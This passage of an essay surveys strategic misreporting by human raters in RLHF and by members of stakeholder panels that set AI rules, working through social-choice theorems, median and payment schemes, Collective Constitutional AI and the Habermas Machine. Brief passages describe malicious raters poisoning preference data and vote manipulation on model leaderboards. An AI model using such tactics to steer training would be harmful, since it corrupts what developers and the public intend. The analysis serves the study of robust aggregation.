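If both raters are honest, the method picks a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the method picks b, and rater 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If rater 2's weights are (0.5, 0.5), the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

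The damage can be much larger when an output has a feature that nobody cares about. In an example adapted from the paper, output a has the features (0.9, 0, 0) and output b has (0, 0.1, 0.99). Rater 1's true weights are (0, 1, 0), and raters 2 and 3 both have (5, 0, 0). The total reward is 9 for a and 0.1 for b. If rater 1 reports (0, 0, 10), b appears to be worth 9.9 and wins. Rater 1 gains 0.1, and the other two each drop from 4.5 to 0. Limiting the size of the weights to 10 does not prevent this, because rater 1's false weights stay within the limit.

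### The cost of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, a strategy-proof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. With ten raters, that is 10%.

For methods that always choose a definite output, the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Every output has its own feature, so raters can have any ranking. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. If at least three outputs can win, a strategy-proof method must follow one rater, say rater 1. Suppose there are k raters, and rater 1 ranks a first and b second, while all the others rank b first and a last. The method picks a, for a total value of about 1, although b would give about k. If only two outputs can win, the raters may all prefer other outputs, which leaves welfare close to zero.

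The paper's appendix extends the bound to randomised methods, but that part of the proof has a gap. It assumes that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and votes between two fixed outputs, whereas Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that depend on one rater. One such rule draws a rater at random and tosses a coin between that rater's first and second choices. No rater can gain by lying under this rule, since a drawn rater's false ranking cannot raise the chance of their first choice above 1/2 or the chance of their top two above 1.

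In the appendix's example, each rater has a different favourite, and all share a second choice worth almost as much. With ten raters, the coin rule picks the shared choice half the time, so the expected total welfare is about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. This is about 55% of the best possible total, far above the claimed limit of 10%.

A different example restores the bound for methods that use only rankings and treat the outputs alike. Each of the ten raters has 99 favourites that nobody else likes and ranks the shared choice 100th, but values all 100 at almost 1. A strategy-proof rule that picks a rater at random cannot give that rater's 100th choice a better chance than any higher choice, so the shared choice wins at most 1% of the time. The expected total value is then at most about 1.1 out of 10, and longer lists of favourites bring it closer to 1. But RLHF labels can also show how strongly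 raters prefer one output to another, and neither argument covers randomised methods that use this information.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

In the earlier budget example, a member could gain by exaggerating if the committee took the mean, but not if it took the median. The same holds when developers fit a score to raters' reports and each rater wants the result to be close to the score they actually favour. A least-squares fit gives the mean, while minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the median.

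Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same idea to the raters' weights in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Compute a separate MLE for each rater from that rater's own labels.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, a region that probably contains the weights behind the labels.
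3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
4. For each policy, find the lowest reward that any of these medians would give it.
5. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

With unlimited data, each region shrinks to a point and the method maximises reward under the median weights. To make this strategy-proof, the paper assumes that the average features that policies can achieve fill a hyperrectangle (a d-dimensional box). The developers can then set each feature anywhere within its range, regardless of the others. The best policy pushes a feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, the majority therefore decides which limit each feature goes to. Exaggerating a weight has no effect because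 its sign stays the same, and reversing the sign can only help the side the rater opposes.

The box assumption is a strong one. An answer can hardly be both very short and very thorough, for example. If the developers can choose only a or b from the table above, or a mixture of the two, exaggeration pays again. Consider three raters with these weights:

| Rater | True weights | Reward from a | Reward from b |
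|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2, 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

With median weights of (1, 0.8), a scores 0.9 and b scores 0.75. If rater 1 reports (2, 0), the medians become (2, 0.8), and b wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Rater 1 has only doubled a true preference, but this changes the winner because the two features now trade off against each other, so the size of the median matters as well as its sign.

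Even when the box assumption holds, limited data leave a small incentive to lie. If a rater's true weight on a feature is slightly positive, noise may make it look negative, and exaggerating protects against this. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

C κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger when rater i's comparisons reveal little about some directions in which a policy could move. Four times as many comparisons per rater roughly halve this limit. If raters exaggerate but keep the correct signs, the welfare guarantee is no worse than under honesty.

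That guarantee limits the loss of welfare to the sum of two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. This ignores logarithmic factors and the coverage of the data. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make about four times as many comparisons. The paper concludes that the method approaches the best policy with enough raters and data.

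This conclusion needs a further condition, because the proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their mean. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2. The median is 1, so the method sets the feature to its upper limit, say 1, and the average reward is −0.2. Setting it to the lower limit, −1, would raise the average reward to 0.2. Adding more raters in the same proportions does not close this gap. The method counts how many raters are on each side, so a majority can outweigh a minority that cares more, even when this lowers the average reward.

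### Comparing models by their effects

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They ask which strategy-proof rules are possible once raters have reported the weights, and leave aside how to estimate them.

In their model, each query offers two options. A model with parameters θ picks the first with probability σ(α·θ), where α is the difference between the options' features. The model's impact is

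ψ(θ) = average over queries of α × (σ(α·θ) − 1/2).

A rater's benefit from a model, compared with tossing a coin on every query, is the dot product of the rater's weights and the model's impact vector. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual queries differently.

Suppose half of the queries offer a long or a short answer, and the other half offer a formal or a casual one. The model chooses long answers with probability p and formal ones with probability q. With suitably scaled features, its impact is (p − 1/2, q − 1/2). A rater with weights (3, −1) gets 3(p − 1/2) − (q − 1/2), which is highest when the model always chooses long over short and casual over formal. The possible impacts form a square. With other queries they form a more complicated shape, but it is always convex and symmetric around zero. Finding the model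 with the highest total welfare then means maximising a linear function over this shape.

A rule for choosing an impact is strategy-proof exactly when, for each rater, the other raters' reports determine a menu of impacts and the rule picks that rater's favourite from it. Suppose three raters settle both kinds of query by majority, and the first two both want long answers but disagree about formality. The third rater's menu then contains only long answers, either formal or casual, whatever that rater reports. This condition describes every strategy-proof rule but does not list them. Listing them for people who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem, even for ordinary lotteries.

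Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one large family of strategy-proof rules, in which raters vote separately on each query. The rule may choose by majority or by chance, provided that more votes for an option never make it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote is decisive. This is the issue-by-issue voting described earlier for separable preferences, and honesty is again best because a rater's total reward is a sum over queries. These rules do not need the box assumption, because features can be linked within a query as long as the queries are separate.

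Random dictatorship belongs to this family, and it does not require a separate model for each rater. Suppose three raters want long and formal, long and casual, and short and formal answers. Drawing one rater at random with equal probability gives long answers two-thirds of the time and formal answers two-thirds of the time. A single model that gives long answers with probability p = 2/3 and formal answers with probability q = 2/3 gives each rater the same expected benefit as the draw. If all three wanted long answers, p would have to be 1, which a model with finite parameters can approach but not reach.

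### When RLHF gives raters no reason to lie

RLHF with pooled labels is also close to this family. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if training and deployment use the same mix of queries, RLHF has the same impact as drawing a rater for each query and following that rater's label. If raters always choose the output they prefer, this procedure is a form of voting by query, so RLHF is strategy-proof.

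That seems to contradict the 60/40 example, where the raters also answer without noise. The difference lies in what the model does with the scores. Suppose the deployed model sees two of the three outputs at a time, with each pair equally common, and chooses between them with the fitted probabilities. Overall it picks each output in proportion to its Borda points:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
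| Everyone is honest | 40.0% | 46.7% | 13.3% |
| 21 raters report x, z, y | 40.0% | 39.7% | 20.3% |

When a model produces outputs in proportion to their Borda points, the lie only replaces some of the y outputs with z, which the liars like less. This is the lottery described earlier, and it is strategy-proof. A model that always produces the output with the highest score follows the Borda rule, so raters can get an output they prefer by lying. Training hard for high reward brings a model closer to this second kind.

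Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier paper to noise in the labels. When labels are noisy, a rater who slightly prefers x to y might choose x only 60% of the time. By always choosing x, that rater appears to have a much stronger preference. With ten equally weighted raters and one kind of query, this raises the chance that the model picks x by 4 percentage points, and a stronger exaggeration always gains the rater more. Without noise, all raters choose their preferred output every time, so they cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

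It is odd to call this manipulation, because the noisy model would count a rater as dishonest for thinking carefully and always picking the output they prefer, which the instructions usually ask for. Misreporting under Pessimistic Social Welfare is more serious, because the rater in the first table pretends to dislike a feature they do not care about. That method also adopts the policy with the highest estimated welfare instead of choosing at random, so removing the noise would not make it strategy-proof.

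### What random dictatorship costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from real choices in four datasets and compared an equal random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare. The loss in the table is the share of the welfare-maximising model's gain over a coin toss that random dictatorship does not achieve. The majority margin is the average difference between the shares of people on each side of a query.

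| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare loss | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients who need a transplant | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more, because a randomly drawn person usually makes the choice that maximises welfare when most people are on the same side. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an average split of 83 to 17, and a margin of 0.41 to about 70 to 30.

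The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The fitted weights correctly predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices in a sample of 200 participants, compared with 87.8% for kidney allocation, 79.5% for food rescue and 74.5% for Community Alignment. The predicted probabilities for Moral Machine were also worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with a log loss of 1.005 against 0.693. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore probably estimation error. All four comparisons also assume that people's recorded choices are honest, so they measure what is lost by using a strategy-proof rule but not how much lying it would prevent.

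In theory the loss can be far larger. Suppose nine raters have a weight of 1 in favour of long answers and one has a weight of 100 against them. An equal draw produces long answers 90% of the time, for a total welfare of 0.4 × (9 − 100) = −36.4. Always giving short answers would yield 45.5. The rule cannot rely on the tenth rater's reported weight, because the other nine could then claim weights of 100 too.

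In the Community Alignment data, which cover 2,387 people, the welfare-maximising model, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would. A developer can prevent this by setting a floor on each person's welfare and maximising total welfare subject to that floor. However, a floor can reward raters who exaggerate. If the floor is −0.1 and a rater's true welfare is −0.05, the rater can triple every weight they report so that their welfare appears to be −0.15, and the developer must then change the model in their favour.

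### Payments and weights for accuracy

Payments can also discourage lies. Several proposals for RLHF extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which participants pay for the loss their reports cause others. In the first example of this section, rater 1's lie replaces a with b and reduces rater 2's reward by 0.5. If rater 1 must pay that amount, lying leaves a net reward of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for honesty.

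*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a 2024 scheme by Sun and colleagues that uses payments to make honest reports optimal when developers combine several reward models. The scheme requires the developers to express rewards in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical, and it is hard to imagine charging hired raters for having influential opinions.

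Hao and Duan propose adjusting each rater's influence instead. In every round, raters report how likely they think one answer is to be better than another, and the developers train on a weighted average of these reports. The developers later find out which answer was right. In the paper's main example, a navigation service asks drivers whether a road is congested and checks their reports against road sensors.

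A careless way of updating the weights can encourage lies. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth (which is 0 or 1), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hao and Duan instead multiply the rater's current weight by

1 − α × (squared error),

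where α sets the size of the adjustment. If a rater believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. The rater in the example expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8.

With N raters and T rounds, the total squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(T ln N/2). For 50 raters, this bound is about 0.13 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.013 after 100,000. The median of the reports has no such bound, since two inaccurate raters can outvote an accurate one forever. Another common approach estimates the truth from the reports and gives more weight to raters who agree with that estimate. Hao and Duan show that this approach encourages raters to follow the majority.

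Their scheme suits a jury better than a committee because it needs a correct answer that the developers can check, and there is none when 60 raters prefer x and 40 prefer y. It also assumes that raters want a high weight for its own sake. A rater who wants to change the model might accept a lower weight later in exchange for more influence now. Even a rater who cares only about influence may want to maximise their share of the total weight, which is slightly different from maximising their expected weight, as the proof assumes.

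### Careless and malicious raters

Strategy-proof rules address raters who lie to get a model they prefer. They do not help with careless raters, who are not responding to incentives. Suppose a random fifth of the answers in the 60/40 example are coin tosses. The Borda totals become 132 for y, 116 for x and 52 for z. The random answers move every total towards the average of 100 but do not change the order.

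Repeating questions exposes careless raters and other noise, but it may not expose strategic raters. The 21 liars in the example can say every time that they prefer z to y, which makes them indistinguishable from honest raters with the ranking x, z, y.

Malicious raters want to make the model worse for everyone. Getting them to report honestly does not protect the model, because their true favourite is a bad output. In the 60/40 example, none of the original 100 raters ranks z first, but 61 additional raters who did could give it the highest score if they divided their second places well. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on malicious raters. Researchers in that area usually assume that an attacker controls a limited fraction of the data, and they try to limit the damage. Some defences work against both kinds of rater. For example, if all honest raters give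 a feature a positive weight, a minority of attackers cannot make the median negative.

### Evidence that raters misreport

Hao and Duan cite research that found a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. The workers claimed experience, devices or personal characteristics they did not have. Hao and Duan also mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, which they interpret as an attempt to gain influence over the final forecast. Both cases show that people misreport when it benefits them, but neither group was trying to steer a language model.

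Steering a model with false comparisons is harder than passing a screening question. The 21 liars must know that y is the main rival to x, and there must be enough of them to change the result. Even in Kube and Puppe's committees of three, where one ballot could decide the outcome, few informed members told the lie that would have helped them unless they had seen the other ballots. A hired rater who labels a few hundred pairs among thousands has much less influence and usually knows less about the other raters.

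The incentive is stronger for an organised group, or for someone with a stake in a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. If the leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores to those votes, supporters of one model can help it by voting against its closest rival, even when that rival gives the better answer. They can identify that rival from the published ranking.

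## Stakeholder panels that set rules for a model

A stakeholder panel votes on general statements about how a model should behave, and the developers turn the accepted statements into training instructions. Raters who compare particular outputs rarely know how much one comparison matters, but panel members usually know what their votes are for. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

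Developers call a set of such rules a constitution. In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses instead of relying only on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Halpern and colleagues point out that this moves the problem of combining people's views from outputs to principles, and that someone must still decide what happens when principles conflict.

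A vote on a principle can affect far more conversations than a label for one pair of outputs, so a panel member may have more reason to misreport than a hired rater. Principles can also be logically linked, which causes a further problem.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a panel of three considers how a model should handle questions about picking locks. It has three statements to judge:

- a: Detailed answers would help burglars.
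- b: Burglars could not easily find the same information elsewhere.
- c: The model should refuse to give detailed answers.

All three members agree that the model should refuse if and only if a and b are both true.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, majorities accept both premises of an argument but reject the conclusion that follows from them. As in a majority cycle, the majority views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent.

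*Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) compares two ways to avoid the contradiction, using a university tenure committee as the example. Under premise-based voting, the panel votes on a and b and derives c from them, so the model refuses. Under conclusion-based voting, the panel votes only on c, so the model answers.

If members care only about the conclusion, premise-based voting gives some of them a reason to lie. Member 3 wants the model to answer and can get this result by voting against b, which then loses two to one. Member 2 can do the same by voting against a. Such members cannot gain by lying under conclusion-based voting.

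For members 2 and 3, voting against both premises is never worse than voting honestly. If both do so, both premises fail and the model answers, just as under conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List prove that when members care only about the conclusion, the two procedures always have equilibria that reach the same one. But premise-based voting can then put reasons on record that most members don't believe. Here the panel would deny that detailed answers help burglars, although two of its three members believe they do.

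### Which rules are safe from false judgements

Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group about a statement can bring the group round by reporting false judgements, on that statement or on others. They prove that a rule which accepts all consistent and complete judgements is non-manipulable if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Independence: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement.
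- Monotonicity: gaining a supporter never turns an accepted statement into a rejected one.

Under independence, each statement has its own yes-or-no vote, so by the earlier result for two alternatives, false judgements cannot help if and only if the vote is monotonic. If independence fails, some two profiles have the same votes on a statement but different results on it. If we change the first profile into the second one member at a time, the result on that statement changes at some step, although the member who switches has the same view of it before and after. That member disagrees with the result in one of the two cases and could get the other result by misreporting.

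Premise-based voting fails independence because the judgement on c depends on the votes on a and b. Like the issue-by-issue voting described earlier, majority voting on every statement meets both conditions, but it can produce the contradiction in the table.

Whether members use an opportunity to manipulate depends on their motives. Non-manipulability is equivalent to strategy-proofness if members want the group's judgements to be as close as possible to their own. In that case, if one set of group judgements matches a member's views wherever another does, the member likes it at least as much. Dietrich and List give the counterexample of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but does not want the group to conclude this, because the group would then raise taxes on emissions. An employee of an AI company on a panel about AI rules could be in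 a similar position. Members who care only about the premises have no reason to lie under premise-based voting.

When statements are linked as in the example, almost no rules meet the two conditions. Dietrich and List consider rules that allow members to submit any consistent and complete judgements, always return consistent and complete judgements, and can accept or reject each statement, depending on the judgements submitted. They prove that such a rule is non-manipulable only if it is a dictatorship. This counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies whenever a chain of entailments leads from any statement, or its negation, to any other, where each step may use further statements on the list. For example, given that the model should not refuse, accepting a entails rejecting b.

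A panel can avoid the theorem by leaving some statements undecided, which is easier for a constitution than for a court. For example, it might accept a statement only with a large supermajority. Suppose the members also vote on whether c follows from a and b. The largest set of statements that contradict each other only when all are accepted then has four: a, b, "c follows from a and b", and "not c". If a panel of 100 members with a threshold of 76 votes accepted all four, at most 24 members would have rejected each statement, so at most 96 would have rejected at least one. At least four members would then have accepted all four statements, which no consistent person can do. The panel therefore can never accept the whole contradiction, but it may leave many statements undecided.

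### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited a panel of 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations turned the panel's votes into a constitution.

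The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and the participants contributed 1,127. After moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible, 275 remained. The participants cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each on average.

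Polis then sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, A and B, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score of a statement s, its group-aware consensus, is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s),

where each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with s. The researchers took the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses.

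*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly true. A statement needs at least 72.3% support in each group, so the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one. But the score protects only minorities that the sorting detects. If 14% of each group oppose a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and gets in, even if all its opponents belong to the same religious minority.

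Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same on language (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, so these results do not establish that the panel got the behaviour it voted for.

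The rule would meet Dietrich and List's two conditions if the groups and the cut-off were fixed in advance, but both depend on the votes. Suppose group A has 70 members and group B has 30, and a statement has 63 supporters in A and 26 in B. Its score is 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78, so it gets in. Without changing their votes on this statement, the seven opponents in A could copy group B's votes on other statements until Polis moved them to B. Support would then be 63 out of 63 in A and 26 out of 37 in B, for a score of 0.70, and the statement would fail.

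This lie requires coordination and knowledge of how group B votes. A simpler lie is possible because statements compete for 95 places. A participant can vote against a statement they like to make room for one they like more. Submitting the same idea in many wordings would not help, because the researchers merged similar statements. The paper's main text reports no test for strategic voting.

### The Habermas Machine

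The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a group can endorse together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group usually had five members, and the procedure was as follows:

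1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts candidate statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group will see.
4. The members rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
5. The members privately write critiques of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.
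6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, gives 32 candidates and the Schulze method as examples for the simulated election. The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares the strength of chains of pairwise majorities. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote under the rule the system uses.

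In 75 groups with a human mediator, members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, although mediators could earn a bonus for winning. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In three further experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Their views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

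The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that members can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, but they do not see one another's ballots, so they would find it hard to tell which one would help.

Members can also manipulate the result through their written opinions, which affect both the drafts and the predicted rankings. The essay notes that adding up predicted strengths of preference could reward people who overstate their views. Rankings reduce this problem, but an exaggerated opinion can still change the predicted order. The essay also reports that, after the critiques, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight. A member of the majority might therefore gain influence by writing as a dissenter.

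Tessler and colleagues mention that people in ordinary discussions may take extreme positions to increase their influence, and they say that fair use of their system requires good faith. None of their four research questions concerns strategic misreporting.

### Recent proposals and deployed models

Of these two procedures, only Collective Constitutional AI has influenced a deployed model, and only slightly. The two models in the experiment were for research, but in 2024 Anthropic added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The Habermas Machine generated statements about British public policy and set no rules for a model.

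In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it treats as the "final authority" on how the model should behave. The company hopes that publishing it will help people give useful feedback, which is a much looser form of influence than a vote.

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) proposes asking stakeholders to accept or reject mixtures of finished models. In its example, a strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while a lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital accepts at most 9% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending two-thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one does, with rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%.

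The model assumes that stakeholders answer honestly, but they may have reason not to. The hospital's and the safety team's requirements are both met if the strict version handles between 62.5% and 70% of conversations. If the hospital wants as few refusals as possible, it can claim that the highest refusal rate it will accept is 8.25%. The only mixture both would then accept has the strict version handling 62.5% of conversations, which gives the hospital the fewest refusals the safety team allows. Claiming an even lower limit could backfire, because no mixture would satisfy both and the developer might choose to leave the hospital's requirement unmet.

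### Random selection, deliberation and the agenda

Random selection makes it hard for an interest group to fill a panel with its own members, and it also protects people outside the panel. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more versions to mix, a deterministic method that asks only K of n stakeholders may leave n − K more of them dissatisfied than necessary. A random sample gives a guarantee for the whole population, and the sample size needed for a given percentage error does not grow with the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, the mixture chosen from a random sample of 120 averaged fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible mixture.

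Deliberation could help by giving disagreement a simpler structure. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member about everything, so its judgements are consistent. Voting on each statement is then also non-manipulable. The lock-picking panel does not have this structure. Each member is alone in their view of one statement and would have to stand at an end of the line, which is impossible with more than two members.

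Advocates of deliberative democracy also argue that discussion makes people care about reasons as well as outcomes, which would make premise-based voting safer. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question and leave strategic behaviour in deliberation to later research. The convergence in the Habermas Machine experiments is encouraging, but people can move towards a shared position without acquiring this structure or losing their reasons to misreport.

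Neither remedy limits the power of whoever sets the agenda. Even if every member of the lock-picking panel is honest, the organiser can get a refusal by asking about the premises, or an answer by asking only about the conclusion. In the Anthropic project, the researchers chose the population, the first statements and the cut-off of 0.723. Half of the 275 statements scored at least 0.70, so a slightly lower cut-off would probably have let in more. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between the accepted principles.

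Huang and colleagues think their 21 initial statements had little influence, since participants submitted most of the statements on the final list. That seems reasonable, but the influence of moderation is harder to dismiss. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the means to do so. Participants might still have wanted the developer to know they supported it.

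Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, worry that developers could use technical arguments to override collective input. They propose public involvement at every stage, from whether to build a system to how it behaves in use. They say each stakeholder group's weight should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. They do not evaluate a concrete procedure, and such a council would need its own agenda and voting rule.

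Even if random selection and deliberation move manipulation from the members to the organisers, they can make it easier to detect, because organisers can publish their choices for others to check, while a false ballot looks like an honest one. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data and the code they used to build the constitution, so critics can calculate which statements a different cut-off or grouping would have selected. But critics cannot calculate how participants would have voted on statements that the moderators removed before participants saw them.
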